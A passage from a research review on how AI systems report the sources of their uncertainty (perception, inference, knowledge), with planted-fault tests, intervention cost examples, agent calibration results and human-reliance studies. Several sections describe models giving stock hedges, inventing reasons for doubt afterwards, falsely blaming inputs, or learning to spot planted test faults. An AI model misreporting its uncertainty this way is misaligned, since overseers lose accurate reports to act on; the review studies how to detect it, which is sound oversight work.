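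However, the reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning was sound. If the assistant misreads 1.5 as 15 and then calculates perfectly, it loses reward for being confident in its reasoning. The penalties also distort the stated confidence figures. If both penalties have a weight of 1 and the answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model gets the most reward by stating 58% confidence in the answer and 40% in the reasoning, whether the doubt comes from the photograph or the calculation.

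*Beyond "I Don't Know"* gives each source of uncertainty its own label. The researchers rewrote mathematics problems to remove a necessary condition ("data uncertain") or to make them extremely difficult ("model uncertain"), and mixed them with the original problems. A correct answer or label earned 1 point. A model that couldn't solve an ordinary problem got 0 for admitting it and −1 for a wrong answer or for blaming the problem. On ordinary problems, admitting a limit therefore gives the best expected score when the model's chance of being right is below 50%.

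| F1 score on reasoning questions | Faulty question | Model's own limits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 68.6% | 23.3% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning | 21.4% | 13.3% |
| After training with source labels | 68.5% | 53.5% |

Accuracy stayed about the same in all three cases. Ordinary training on answerable problems made the model much worse at detecting faulty questions, while training with source labels preserved that ability and made the model better at recognizing its own limits. On knowledge questions, which the training did not include, its score for recognizing its own limits rose only from 7.6% to 20.7%.

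*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) also argues that rewarding the final answer is not enough when a question lacks a premise. Its method gives the most reward for asking about the missing premise, less for giving an answer conditional on it, and even less for abstaining.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* uses mutually exclusive labels, so chart A would again need a separate probability for each source. Engineers could apply the Brier score to each probability. If there is a 30% chance that the reading is wrong, stating 30% gives an average penalty of 0.21, while stating 0% gives 0.30. Scoring requires knowing whether the reading was wrong. A typed copy of the chart would show this, while labels from probes would include the probes' errors.

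### Testing a report with planted faults

An engineer who plants a fault knows what a truthful report should mention. Each test changes one thing in a clear chart that the assistant handles correctly.

| Planted change | What a truthful report should do |
|---|---|
| Fade the decimal point | Express more doubt about the reading of the dose |
| Smudge the ward number | Express no more doubt about the dose |
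| Remove the unit from the weight | Ask for the unit, without blaming the handwriting |
| Replace the second drug with one approved after training ended | Express more doubt about interactions |
| Insert a wrong step into the working that the assistant must continue | Express more doubt about the calculation |

Stock phrases can pass such a test unless the engineer also checks the unchanged charts. Suppose the assistant's report includes "the handwriting may be unclear" for 90% of the charts with a faded decimal point and 85% of the clear ones. The fault then raised the rate of that warning by only five percentage points. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes evidence for Kirchhof and colleagues' worry that a model's stated doubt may only imitate its training data. Yona and colleagues warn of a subtler version, in which a model learns to hedge whenever a question mentions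 something rare. Engineers could detect this by checking whether the model hedges as often about rare drugs it describes accurately as about those it doesn't.

The engineer can catch a reason invented afterwards by removing the supposed cause. If the assistant cites the handwriting as the source of its doubt, its doses should vary less when it receives a typed copy of the chart. If they vary just as much as before, the handwriting did not explain the variation.

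False blame on the input is easiest to detect when the input is sound. The engineer can use clear, complete charts that involve unfamiliar drugs or difficult calculations, and count how often the assistant attributes its failures to the photograph or the prescriber. UA-Bench does this with text questions, but its F1 score combines false blame with wrong answers given without warning. Reporting the two rates separately would show which problem training needs to fix.

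Some checks don't need a planted fault. Rosa argues that a stored probability counts as a system's own uncertainty only if it has the right effects. For example, a system that is 90% sure of a claim should be 10% sure of its opposite. Damani and colleagues ran a similar check by adding up a model's confidence in competing answers, only one of which could be right. With RLCR, the totals were close to 100% on familiar questions but often higher on unfamiliar ones.

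A planted fault doesn't always create doubt. An assistant that knows the drug's normal range may read a faded, handwritten 1.5 without hesitation, and its report would then be truthful without mentioning the handwriting. Engineers should therefore measure whether the fault changed the model's answers or probabilities, as Sun and colleagues did with their inserted words. They should also keep some kinds of fault out of training. Otherwise, the assistant could learn to recognise artificial fading and report it as the source of its doubt every time, even when the real problem is a drug interaction it doesn't know.

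## Choosing the intervention from the reported source

Naming the source of a doubt is useful only if it leads the overseer to a better action. For each source, the table lists actions that can resolve the doubt and similar actions that may not.

| Source of doubt | What can resolve it | What may not |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A new photograph, another angle or a different sensor | Running the same model again on the same photograph |
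| Inference | A check of the working, a calculator or a different model | More reasoning by the same model, which may repeat its mistake |
| Knowledge | A reference book, a search or an expert | A second model with similar training, which may have the same gap |
| Ambiguous request | A question to the person who made it | A search for something that only that person knows |

Each remedy in the middle column brings in evidence that the suspected fault has not affected. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) explains why this matters for robots. If a robot mistakes one object for another, the mistake can affect its understanding of the task, its movements and its record of the result, so all three may be wrong even though they agree.

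Perceptual doubt and an ambiguous request can look alike, because in both cases the system can't choose between several candidates. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026), a robot had to select a medicine that was not among those in view. It found the medicine by taking new views, while versions with a fixed view could only choose among the wrong medicines. The paper recommends a new view when the missing information is somewhere in the scene, and a question when the scene is clear but the user has not stated a preference.

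For text questions, *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (2026) proposes searching when the system lacks information and reasoning further when its answers conflict. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent scores how much the request leaves open before it acts, then separately scores its confidence in the action. A high score for the request suggests asking the user to clarify, even if the agent is confident in its next step.

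### When to stop

When continuing could cause serious harm and no available check would reduce the risk in time, stopping is right whatever the source of doubt. For example, if a dose might be ten times too high and nobody can reach the prescriber or see the original chart, the pharmacist should withhold it without first working out whether the assistant misread or miscalculated.

Some systems build this rule into separate equipment. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes an AI system that forecasts how leaked hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. Operators see the forecast with its confidence bounds and can act early. But if the measured concentration reaches the level at which hydrogen can burn, an independent system shuts down the fuelling regardless of the forecast.

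An agent should also stop earlier when an action can't be undone. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that handing a task to a person is most useful before such an action, because afterwards the person may be able to fix little. It also describes withholding whole classes of irreversible actions in advance, based on their risk, which limits the damage even when the agent's confidence scores are wrong.

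Stopping can also do harm: a patient may need the drug, and an agent that stops halfway may leave a task in a worse state than if it had never started. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* therefore recommends that a robot seek help when none of its available actions has adequate support.

### When a source label is worth having

Suppose a recommended dose has a 20% chance of containing an error, which is equally likely to be a misread digit or a missing fact. In whatever unit the hospital uses to measure losses, the error would count as 100, a full review as 10, a new photograph as 4 and a lookup as 1. The review catches every error, the photograph fixes only misreadings, and the lookup fixes only missing facts.

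The assistant labels each doubt as perceptual or as a gap in knowledge, and the label is wrong with probability *q* in both directions. A pharmacist who follows the label pays 4 half the time and 1 the other half, or 2.5 on average. A wrong label leaves any error in place, which adds 20% × *q* × 100. The average cost is therefore

2.5 + 20*q*

This is less than the cost of a full review if *q* is below 37.5%. But without a label, the pharmacist could do better than full review by taking a new photograph and looking up the drug every time, which costs 5 and fixes both faults. Following the label costs less than that only if *q* is below 12.5%.

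The pharmacist could also make better use of an imperfect label by always doing the lookup, since it costs so little, and taking a new photograph only when the label gives the image as the source of uncertainty. The cost is then 3 + 10*q*, because the only remaining errors are misreadings that the assistant labelled as missing facts.

| How often the label is wrong | Follow the label | Always look up, photograph if the label says so | Always do both | Full review |
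|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **2.50** | 3.00 | 5 | 10 |
| 5% | **3.50** | **3.50** | 5 | 10 |
| 12.5% | 5.00 | **4.25** | 5 | 10 |
| 20% | 6.50 | **5.00** | **5** | 10 |
| 37.5% | 10.00 | 6.75 | **5** | 10 |

Once the label is wrong a fifth of the time, the pharmacist does just as well ignoring it. Ranking scores such as AUROC and PR-AUC don't give *q*, so engineers would have to estimate it by counting wrong labels on cases where they know the fault, such as charts with planted errors.

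The example assumes that no error needs both repairs, unlike the one on chart A, and that no other kinds of error occur. If a quarter of the errors were arithmetic mistakes, which neither check fixes, doing both checks would cost 10 on average, the same as a full review.

The label would be worthless if a full review cost 1, the same as a lookup, because no label could then lead to a cheaper check. The pharmacist would need only a single calibrated score, and should review every dose with more than a 1% chance of error. A label also adds little when most errors come from one source. If 95% of the errors came from missing facts, looking up every drug would cost 2 on average, and a perfect label would reduce that only to 1.15.

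### Predicting whether an intervention will help

*Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) states the general rule behind this example. An intervention's advantage is its expected value minus the expected value of letting the system continue. A report contains enough information if all cases with the same report have the same best action. Otherwise, the overseer loses the difference between the best result with full information and the best result with the report alone. In the drug example, the pharmacist's loss per dose is 5 if she knows only the 20% risk and 2.5 if she also knows the source, so leaving out the source adds 2.5 to the loss.

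Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out tasks such as finding and moving objects. They replayed runs up to a chosen point, then compared letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%, and the risk score could not distinguish the two groups. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

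In a further test with 300 new tasks, the stronger model GPT-5.4 took over when called. A rule based on the risk of failure handed over 48% of the tasks, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. A controller trained on the results of interventions handed over 35%, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate.

These results support predicting what an intervention will achieve, but they don't show that overseers need a source label. The controller used 26 features of the run and did not identify a source. Its average score was only 0.03 higher than the score for quitting every task at the start, on a scale where success scores 1 and failure scores -1. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its answer, the improvement was small.

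An intervention can also ruin a run that would have succeeded. Suppose a check rescues 30% of failing runs and derails 10% of successful ones. It raises the success rate by 10 percentage points if half of all runs would otherwise fail (15 gained, 5 lost), but lowers it by 2 points if only a fifth would. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) found this pattern when a language model acted as critic. The critic's interventions consistently made agents with high success rates worse, and even in favourable conditions the gains were only about 1 to 3 points. The paper recommends a small pilot to measure both effects before deploying such a critic.

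### Asking the user or checking the facts

In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the choice between asking the user and checking external sources. In one of their examples, a customer wants to move to a later flight. Only the customer can say what "later" means, but the ticket number is in the airline's records. An agent that could only ask questions got stuck after asking the customer for the ticket number, and one that could only check records booked the wrong flight.

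The method applies Hou and colleagues' clarification approach to actions. A model proposes five interpretations of what the user wants and estimates the agent's next action under each. If the actions differ between interpretations, the agent asks the user. If the next action is still uncertain within each interpretation, the agent checks records or policies. Otherwise it acts. The agent asks the user first because the answer may affect which facts are worth checking.

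The table shows the share of simulated customer-service tasks that a small model, Qwen3-8B, completed.

| Method | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added help | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Only asks the user | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
| Only checks facts | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% |
| A prompted model chooses | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% |
| Measured uncertainty chooses | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% |

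This experiment has the controls needed to isolate the value of choosing the intervention, which Vo and colleagues' tests of remedies on image questions lacked. Choosing beat only asking the user modestly, by about three retail tasks and two airline tasks, and on airline tasks checking facts alone did slightly better than choosing.

Li and colleagues also classified 19,022 steps from such tasks and found that 89.1% of the missing information was in records, policies or other facts, and 10.9% was on the user's side. Always using the most common remedy would therefore mean checking facts every time, but on retail tasks this did worse than no help. Frequency alone is a poor guide when some kinds of doubt do more damage than others, and one misunderstood goal can probably spoil a task however many facts the agent checks.

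### Doubt that builds up over many steps

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* sorts 120 papers by the source of uncertainty, the method for estimating or using it, and the stage of the agent's work. Besides ambiguity and missing knowledge, it lists three sources that arise when agents act:

- **Tools and surroundings** may return wrong, partial or outdated results. The agent can repeat the query or consult another source.
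- **Earlier steps** may contain errors that later steps build on. The agent can make a new plan or return to a point before the error.
- **Other agents** may agree only because they share a mistake. The system can give their claims different weights, appoint an arbiter or keep a record of dissent.

Whether uncertainty is classed as aleatoric or epistemic can also change when it concerns a tool result. If a hospital database returns an unreliable value for a patient's weight, the uncertainty counts as aleatoric at that step because it comes from the observation rather than the model, but a second query may remove it.

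Perceptual errors are especially hard to catch later. Once an agent misreads a screen, the misreading becomes part of its record of the task, and later confidence scores may be calculated as if it were correct. If the assistant wrongly reads 15 at its second step and places the order at its ninth, checking only the ninth step won't reveal the error. A source report for an agent therefore needs to include the step where the doubt arose as well as the type of doubt.

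As with scores for perception and reasoning, multiplying the confidence of the steps doesn't give the reliability of the whole task. If two steps each succeed half the time, the product is 25%. But they succeed together half the time if both need the same coin flip to land heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

The paper proposes a way to test agents' confidence over time. At every step, the agent states the probability that the whole task will succeed, and researchers compare this with the outcome. They report the signed difference separately for early and late steps, because overconfidence at one stage can cancel out underconfidence at another. They also compare the agent's forecasts with those of a simple model that uses only the number of steps taken so far.

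The first test used 300 questions that required an agent to look up articles. Qwen2.5-32B was underconfident by 17 percentage points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth, which only 15 runs reached. The more recent Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more questions correctly (72% versus 66%) but was overconfident at every step. Its overall calibration error was 0.25, twice Qwen's.

They then tested two smaller models on ALFWorld, with up to 50 steps per task. They counted a step as an error if it left the agent further from the goal, according to an expert planning program.

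| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 51% | 32% |
| Forecast minus actual success, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Forecast minus actual success, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |
| AUROC of the agent's forecast | 0.533 | 0.293 |
| AUROC of the number of steps alone | 0.755 | 0.768 |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
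| Average confidence in the action that was the first error | 86% | 84% |
| Tasks completed after an error | 10% | 8% |

The number of steps in a run predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast, because failing runs tend to last longer. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, so the runs it was more confident about were more likely to fail. Recalibration reduced its calibration error almost to zero, but only by giving nearly every run the same score.

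The errors also clustered in the same runs. For Qwen, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of no error so far, but the measured figure was 62%. A run without early errors was therefore safer than the product suggested, while a run with one was likely to fail. The agent returned to its earlier state after about 60% of first errors but still rarely completed the task, which the paper attributes to the steps spent undoing the error.

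An overseer needs the warning early, but these agents were confident when they made their first mistake. The long tests used only small models, and stronger ones may give better warnings. The experiments measured overall confidence, not the source of the uncertainty. The paper lists identifying the source and choosing the matching response as an open problem.

### Thresholds and limited review time

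A threshold for intervening should be based on the losses involved. In the drug example, a full review has a loss of 10 and an error has a loss of 100, so if review is the only option, it is worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds 10%. The developer can supply a calibrated probability, but the hospital should set the threshold because it knows how much harm a delay or an overdose does. Researchers often choose thresholds in other ways. Li and colleagues picked the pair of thresholds that best reproduced the labels on 240 sample steps, which ignores how much worse a wrong booking is than a needless question.

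A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how much time the overseer has. Suppose one chart has a 10% chance of a misreading that would cause 100 units of harm, and a new photograph takes four minutes. Another has a 6% chance of a missed interaction that would cause 50 units of harm, and a lookup takes one minute. The photograph prevents an expected 10 units of harm, or 2.5 per minute, while the lookup prevents 3 per minute. A pharmacist who is short of time should do the lookup first, even though that chart has the lower risk and smaller possible harm. A single score would rank the charts in the opposite order, so reporting the source is useful here even if the labels only confirm which kind of check to make.

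Reporting several sources can also produce more false alarms. Suppose a pharmacist receives 200 recommendations a day, of which 190 are correct. One alarm that goes off for 10% of correct recommendations gives 19 false alarms. Three separate alarms for perception, inference and knowledge, each with the same 10% rate, would flag about 51 correct recommendations if their false alarms were independent. To keep the total at 19, each alarm could go off for only about 3.5% of correct recommendations, and the stricter thresholds would miss more real errors.

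*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* warns that a poorly presented estimate can cause needless escalation, too much trust, or alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings. It recommends judging warnings by how many failures people prevent, how many they miss and how often they respond to false alarms. Moghaddam and Alipour found that only 10 of the 50 works they reviewed modelled any uncertainty about the person. Few systems could therefore detect that an overseer had begun to ignore them.

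One way to limit the alarms is to interrupt the pharmacist only when a single overall risk score reaches a threshold, and to show the source of uncertainty only for those answers. Reporting the source then adds no interruptions. But the pharmacist may never be told about an easy, worthwhile lookup if the overall risk falls below the threshold.

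## Whether people react differently to different sources of uncertainty

Most experiments on how people react to the source of an AI system's uncertainty have used the older two-way division. Participants are told that the uncertainty is either aleatoric (the outcome is partly random) or epistemic (the model lacks knowledge). Psychologists had already found that people make a similar distinction in everyday speech.

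### "Sure" and "chance"

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, illustrate the distinction with the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. President Obama put the odds that bin Laden was there at 55 to 45, so he was unsure about a fact that was already either true or false. He was also unsure whether the operation would succeed, since such raids can go wrong by chance. If the raid were repeated many times, it would sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, but bin Laden would be there every time or never.

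Young children seem to respond differently to uncertainty about an event that hasn't happened yet and uncertainty about one that has happened but whose result they haven't seen. Fox and Ülkümen describe a 2006 study by Robinson and colleagues in which children aged four to six predicted the colour of a block by placing trays under an orange door and a green door. Before the experimenter drew the block, most children put a tray under each door. Once the experimenter had drawn it but not shown it, most put a tray under only one door, apparently as their best guess.

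Adults tend to use different words for different sources of uncertainty. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) collected 965 statements of uncertainty from two years of the *New York Times*. When the doubt seemed to come from the speaker's own lack of knowledge, 62% of the statements used words such as "sure" and "confident", and when it seemed to come from the outside world, 73% used words such as "chance" and "likely".

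The link is weaker when people choose between two ready-made sentences. The researchers asked 154 students whether "I am __% sure" or "I think there is a __% chance" sounded more natural for various events. Students were only about three percentage points more likely to choose "sure" for each one-point rise in how knowable an event seemed on a seven-point scale. They also tended to choose "sure" for events they thought probable, with an average probability of 75% for the "sure" sentences and 53% for the "chance" sentences.

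Ülkümen and colleagues also found that listeners inferred different reasoning behind the two kinds of statement, even when both described the same event. Readers might therefore infer a gap in an assistant's knowledge if it writes "I am 70% sure", and infer that patients vary if it writes "there is a 70% chance", whether or not either is true. But the newspaper sample left out predictions by machines, and people may not interpret an AI system's words in the same way.

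People also tend to dislike epistemic uncertainty more than chance. Most would rather bet on a ball from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than from one with an unknown mixture, even if they can choose the winning colour. But Fox and Ülkümen note that this preference shrank or disappeared in a 1995 study in which each person priced a bet on only one of the urns. So an experiment that shows each person only one kind of uncertainty might find no difference, even if people would prefer one kind when shown both.

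### Two experiments with house prices

Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether the kind of uncertainty affects how far people follow an AI system's advice. Participants estimated the price of a house, saw the system's estimate and could then revise their own. The researchers measured reliance by the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

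Someone who first guesses $200,000, sees advice of $300,000 and settles on $260,000 has moved $60,000 out of a possible $100,000, so the weight of advice is 0.6. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it. In these experiments the advice was a price range, so the researchers used its midpoint. They left out answers with a weight below 0 or above 1.2.

In the first experiment, 80 participants each priced 12 houses. Half were told that the width of the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and half "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone took a tutorial on their kind of uncertainty and had to pass a test on it. The ranges varied from 3% to 90% on either side of the midpoint.

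People relied less on the advice as the range widened, but naming the source made no significant difference. The coefficient for the epistemic label was −0.003 (*p* = 0.95), though this describes only the difference at zero uncertainty, because the statistical model also lets the label change how quickly reliance falls. The table shows the expected weight of advice at other levels of uncertainty, calculated from the published coefficients, for people whose first estimate was outside the range.

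| Uncertainty of the advice | "Data uncertainty" | "Knowledge uncertainty" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Reliance appears to fall faster when the model lacks knowledge. Holstein and colleagues list this among their conclusions, but the difference in slope was not significant (*p* = 0.08) and could easily be due to chance. The last row is also the least certain, because a range from 10% to 190% of the midpoint includes almost any sensible first estimate. People whose first estimate was already inside the range moved at most about a third of the way to the midpoint, whatever the range's width or label.

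The second experiment, also with 80 people, compared showing a single uncertainty with splitting it into data and knowledge uncertainty. Everyone saw a price range for each of 16 apartments. One group also saw a separate rating for each type of uncertainty, from "very low" to "very high". Average reliance was 0.446 with the separate ratings and 0.475 without them, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.315).

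Within the group that saw the ratings, reliance fell as either kind of uncertainty rose. The average weight of advice was 0.88 when both were very low and 0.18 when both were very high, where participants ignored the advice completely in at least half of the answers. Reliance fell somewhat faster with data uncertainty than with the other kind, the reverse of the pattern in the first experiment, but again the difference was not significant at any level.

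An exploratory analysis found that people who saw uncertainty split into data and knowledge uncertainty rejected highly uncertain advice more often. After correction for multiple comparisons, the *p*-value was 0.026 for high data uncertainty and 0.053 for high knowledge uncertainty. Holstein and colleagues suggest that naming the sources made people more critical. But the other group saw only the price range, without any verbal rating, so the words "very high" could have had the same effect even if no source had been named. A fairer comparison would give the other group a verbal rating of overall uncertainty.

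Both experiments were small. With 40 people in each group, a comparison of two averages has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, but it would miss a difference of 0.4 more than half the time. The results therefore make a large effect of the source unlikely, but a moderate effect is still possible.

The advice was also simulated. In the first experiment, the researchers placed the midpoint further from the true price as the stated uncertainty increased, using the same rule for both groups. The label carried no information about the size of the error, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. The experiment therefore tests whether the words alone change behaviour, but it can't show whether people would use a label that helped them.

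The weight of advice also does not measure accuracy. If the house in the example is worth $200,000, moving 60% of the way to the advice turns a correct initial guess into a $60,000 error. Holstein and colleagues did not examine whether people relied on the advice when they should have.

### How much the source ought to matter

It isn't obvious that people should treat the two kinds of uncertainty alike. Suppose a buyer and an AI system each estimate the typical price of houses like the one for sale. Their errors are independent, with standard deviations of *s*₁ for the buyer and *s*₂ for the system. The actual sale price then differs from the typical price by a random amount that neither can predict. The weight of advice that gives the smallest average squared error is

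*w* = *s*₁² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

The random amount doesn't appear in the formula because it adds the same error whichever estimate the buyer uses. If the buyer's error is $40,000 and the system's is $20,000, the best weight on the system's estimate is 0.8, however much sale prices vary. If the system has less information about this kind of house and its error rises to $40,000, the best weight falls to 0.5. In this model, only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to rely less on the advice.

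The same reasoning applies to the drug chart. If the interaction harms some patients and nobody can tell which, the pharmacist's guess is no better than the assistant's. If the assistant never learned about the interaction, a pharmacist who knows about it should override the dose.

People sometimes have information that the system lacks, and the model doesn't hold in those cases. A buyer who has walked through a house may know why it will sell for less than similar ones. The price difference is random to a system given only the number of bedrooms and the floor area, but the buyer can explain it and so has good reason to rely less on the system's advice.

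Participants in the first house-price experiment had no such extra information, yet they relied less on the advice as data uncertainty increased. They seem to have treated a wide range as a sign of poor advice, regardless of why it was wide. This happened to help them because the simulated errors did grow with the range, but it would help less with a system that correctly reported that prices were unpredictable.

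### Insurance costs and the opposite pattern

*More Than Confidence Scores* (Asrzad, Tripathi and Li, 2026) found that the source did matter. Its 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with the help of an AI system. Randomness in the data and limits in the model's knowledge both reduced reliance compared with predictions with no uncertainty attached, but randomness reduced it more. In the simple model above, knowledge limits should have had the stronger effect.

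*Layers of Uncertainty* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers, reported a stronger effect of aleatoric uncertainty on trust. It also describes 240 people predicting insurance costs in two stages, so it probably reports the same experiment and should not count as a second confirmation. It also found that stating low uncertainty raised trust above the level for predictions alone, while stating high uncertainty lowered it.

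Sample size may partly explain why these results differ from the house-price results. Asrzad and colleagues had three times as many participants as either of those experiments, so they could detect a smaller effect. The second house-price experiment showed a slight tendency in the same direction, which a larger sample might have confirmed. But the first showed a tendency in the opposite direction, so sample size alone does not fully explain the difference.

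People could also react weakly to a model's knowledge limits because they know little about the subject themselves. Someone who knows little about insurance costs has no better estimate to use when the model has gaps. In the formula, if the person's own error is 100 and the model's rises from 20 to 40, the best weight of advice falls only from 0.96 to 0.86. This doesn't explain a stronger reaction to randomness.

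The stronger reaction may come from the wording. People might take "randomness in the data" to mean that the data are bad, and so distrust the whole system. They might also take "limited knowledge" as a sign of honesty. Both explanations are guesses, and testing them would require an experiment that changes the wording but keeps the task and the advice the same.

Small changes in presentation can affect behaviour. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often overall. Marking the relations between parts of an answer did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches to check the answer. The results of the house-price and insurance studies may therefore differ because of how the studies displayed uncertainty as well as which source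 they named.

### What prescribers say they want

Professionals may care more about the source of uncertainty than members of the public do when pricing houses. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe drugs. The survey described two cases that an AI prescribing system had passed to a clinician for review. In one, the right treatment was genuinely unclear (aleatoric uncertainty). In the other, the system lacked knowledge of such cases (epistemic uncertainty). The survey did not use these technical terms.

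When asked how they would review the two cases, 59.8% of the clinicians said the cases required fundamentally different approaches, 9.8% saw only minor differences, 22.7% would approach both in the same way, and the rest were unsure. The clinicians also chose what the system should show them.

| Preferred display | Treatment unclear | System lacks knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Competing options with confidence scores | 71.0% | 36.9% |
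| Clinical data only, with no recommendation | 15.3% | 46.9% |

This fits the simple model, since advice is worth less when the adviser lacks knowledge. LaRocco and colleagues want systems to withhold recommendations in such cases, partly because clinicians tend to defer to an AI system even when it is wrong. But fewer than half of the respondents preferred withholding, and more than a third still wanted to see the options. A hospital that hid every recommendation affected by missing knowledge would be doing something many of its prescribers don't want.

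These are stated preferences, and no respondent reviewed a real case. A clinician who asks for no recommendation might behave differently on a busy ward, because working from the raw data takes longer. Respondents also saw the two cases side by side, whereas a clinician at work would usually see one at a time. Direct comparison tends to make the distinction more noticeable, as the urn studies found. Respondents were also asked whether the cases differed before they were asked about the display, which may have suggested that their display answers should differ too.

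Most respondents came from a single hospital system, and they viewed autonomous prescribing very negatively, with no more than about 5% supporting it for new prescriptions. Some may have chosen "no recommendation" because they did not want an AI system involved at all, although that objection should have affected both cases equally.

LaRocco and colleagues also argue that responsibility for harm should depend on the source of a system's uncertainty, with more falling on the clinician when the treatment was unclear and more on the developer when the system lacked knowledge. Their survey didn't test this directly, because its questions about responsibility varied the system's confidence and whether it had asked for a review, but not the source of its uncertainty.

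### When the reason makes no difference

*Navigating doubt* (2026), a study of medical communication, found that people responded to uncertainty but not to the reason for it. Its 946 Dutch participants imagined having a severe headache that existing medicines did not relieve, then read a message about a new medicine. One version said the medicine would work. The others said this was uncertain because there was little scientific evidence, because experts disagreed, or because the medicine worked only under certain conditions.

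People who read the certain version thought the medicine would be more effective, and were more willing to take it, than people who read an uncertain version. The three uncertain versions did not differ from one another on either measure, or in how credible people found the message. The reason given for the uncertainty made no difference even among people with high health or science literacy.

This null result is more informative than those from the house-price experiments because the groups averaged 236 people. However, the study did not involve AI, and each participant made a single imaginary choice about whether to take the medicine. They could not investigate the uncertainty, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman conceded that its source may not matter when someone must decide at once.

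Explaining an AI system's uncertainty has also had little effect on how people feel about their decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people received an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence out of 7 was 5.78 with the uncertainty explanation, 5.70 with the verdict explanation and 5.78 with none. The groups did not differ in how much they said they relied on the system. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. As with the house prices, the amount of uncertainty influenced people more than the explanation of its source.

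Some people may not react to the source of uncertainty because they misread the uncertainty itself. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 hospital staff, 12 of whom planned shifts as part of their work. The staff used AI forecasts of how much care patients would need and how many nurses would be absent. In one version, each forecast had a shaded band around it, which was wider when the forecast was more uncertain.

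With the bands on screen, participants identified the days on which the plan needed to change with an average F1 score of 0.94. But they scored only 0.38 when asked on which days the forecast of care needs was least uncertain, and 0.31 when asked on which days the forecast of absences was most uncertain. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 out of 7 without the bands and 3.94 with them, although their performance on the planning questions did not change significantly.

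This study did not compare sources of uncertainty, so it can't show whether the source matters to shift planners. But if experienced staff struggle to read one band, separate bands for two or three sources could confuse them further. A sentence such as "the absence forecast is unreliable on Friday because of the school holidays" might be easier to use, but the researchers did not test one.

### Tests closer to perception, inference and knowledge

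These studies mostly test the aleatoric-epistemic split, and none compares perceptual, inferential and knowledge uncertainty. Their results may not carry over, because the three-way labels are more specific about what to check. A pharmacist who reads "the decimal point is faint" knows where to look, whereas a house buyer who reads "knowledge uncertainty" learns that the system has seen few similar houses, which the buyer can't do much about.

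The closest experiment to this question split an AI system's advice by type of input. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with help from a system that combined photographs with written specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the advice based on the photographs alone and on the specifications alone.

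Showing people the two conclusions made them follow the combined advice more often when the conclusions agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed. The advice was, by design, right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no reason for extra trust and participants were right to ignore disagreement. In a real system, though, disagreement could be a useful warning.

The result suggests that source reports could give false reassurance. If an assistant separately states high confidence in its reading and in its calculation, the pharmacist may treat these as two independent confirmations. They may not be, since a calculation can be sound even when it uses a misread digit. A report that mentions only the doubtful sources would avoid this problem. Mishra and colleagues similarly suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict.

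In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied uncertainty about which object an instruction refers to. They compared messages with and without a warning, but did not compare warnings about different sources of uncertainty.

A direct test would also need a different measure, because people can react to the source without changing how far they follow the advice. Suppose two pharmacists both hold back a dose of 105 milligrams, then one takes a new photograph and the other looks up the interaction. Their weight of advice is the same at that point, but only one may be doing the right check. A measure of agreement would also miss the behaviour of the people in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* who checked less without agreeing more.

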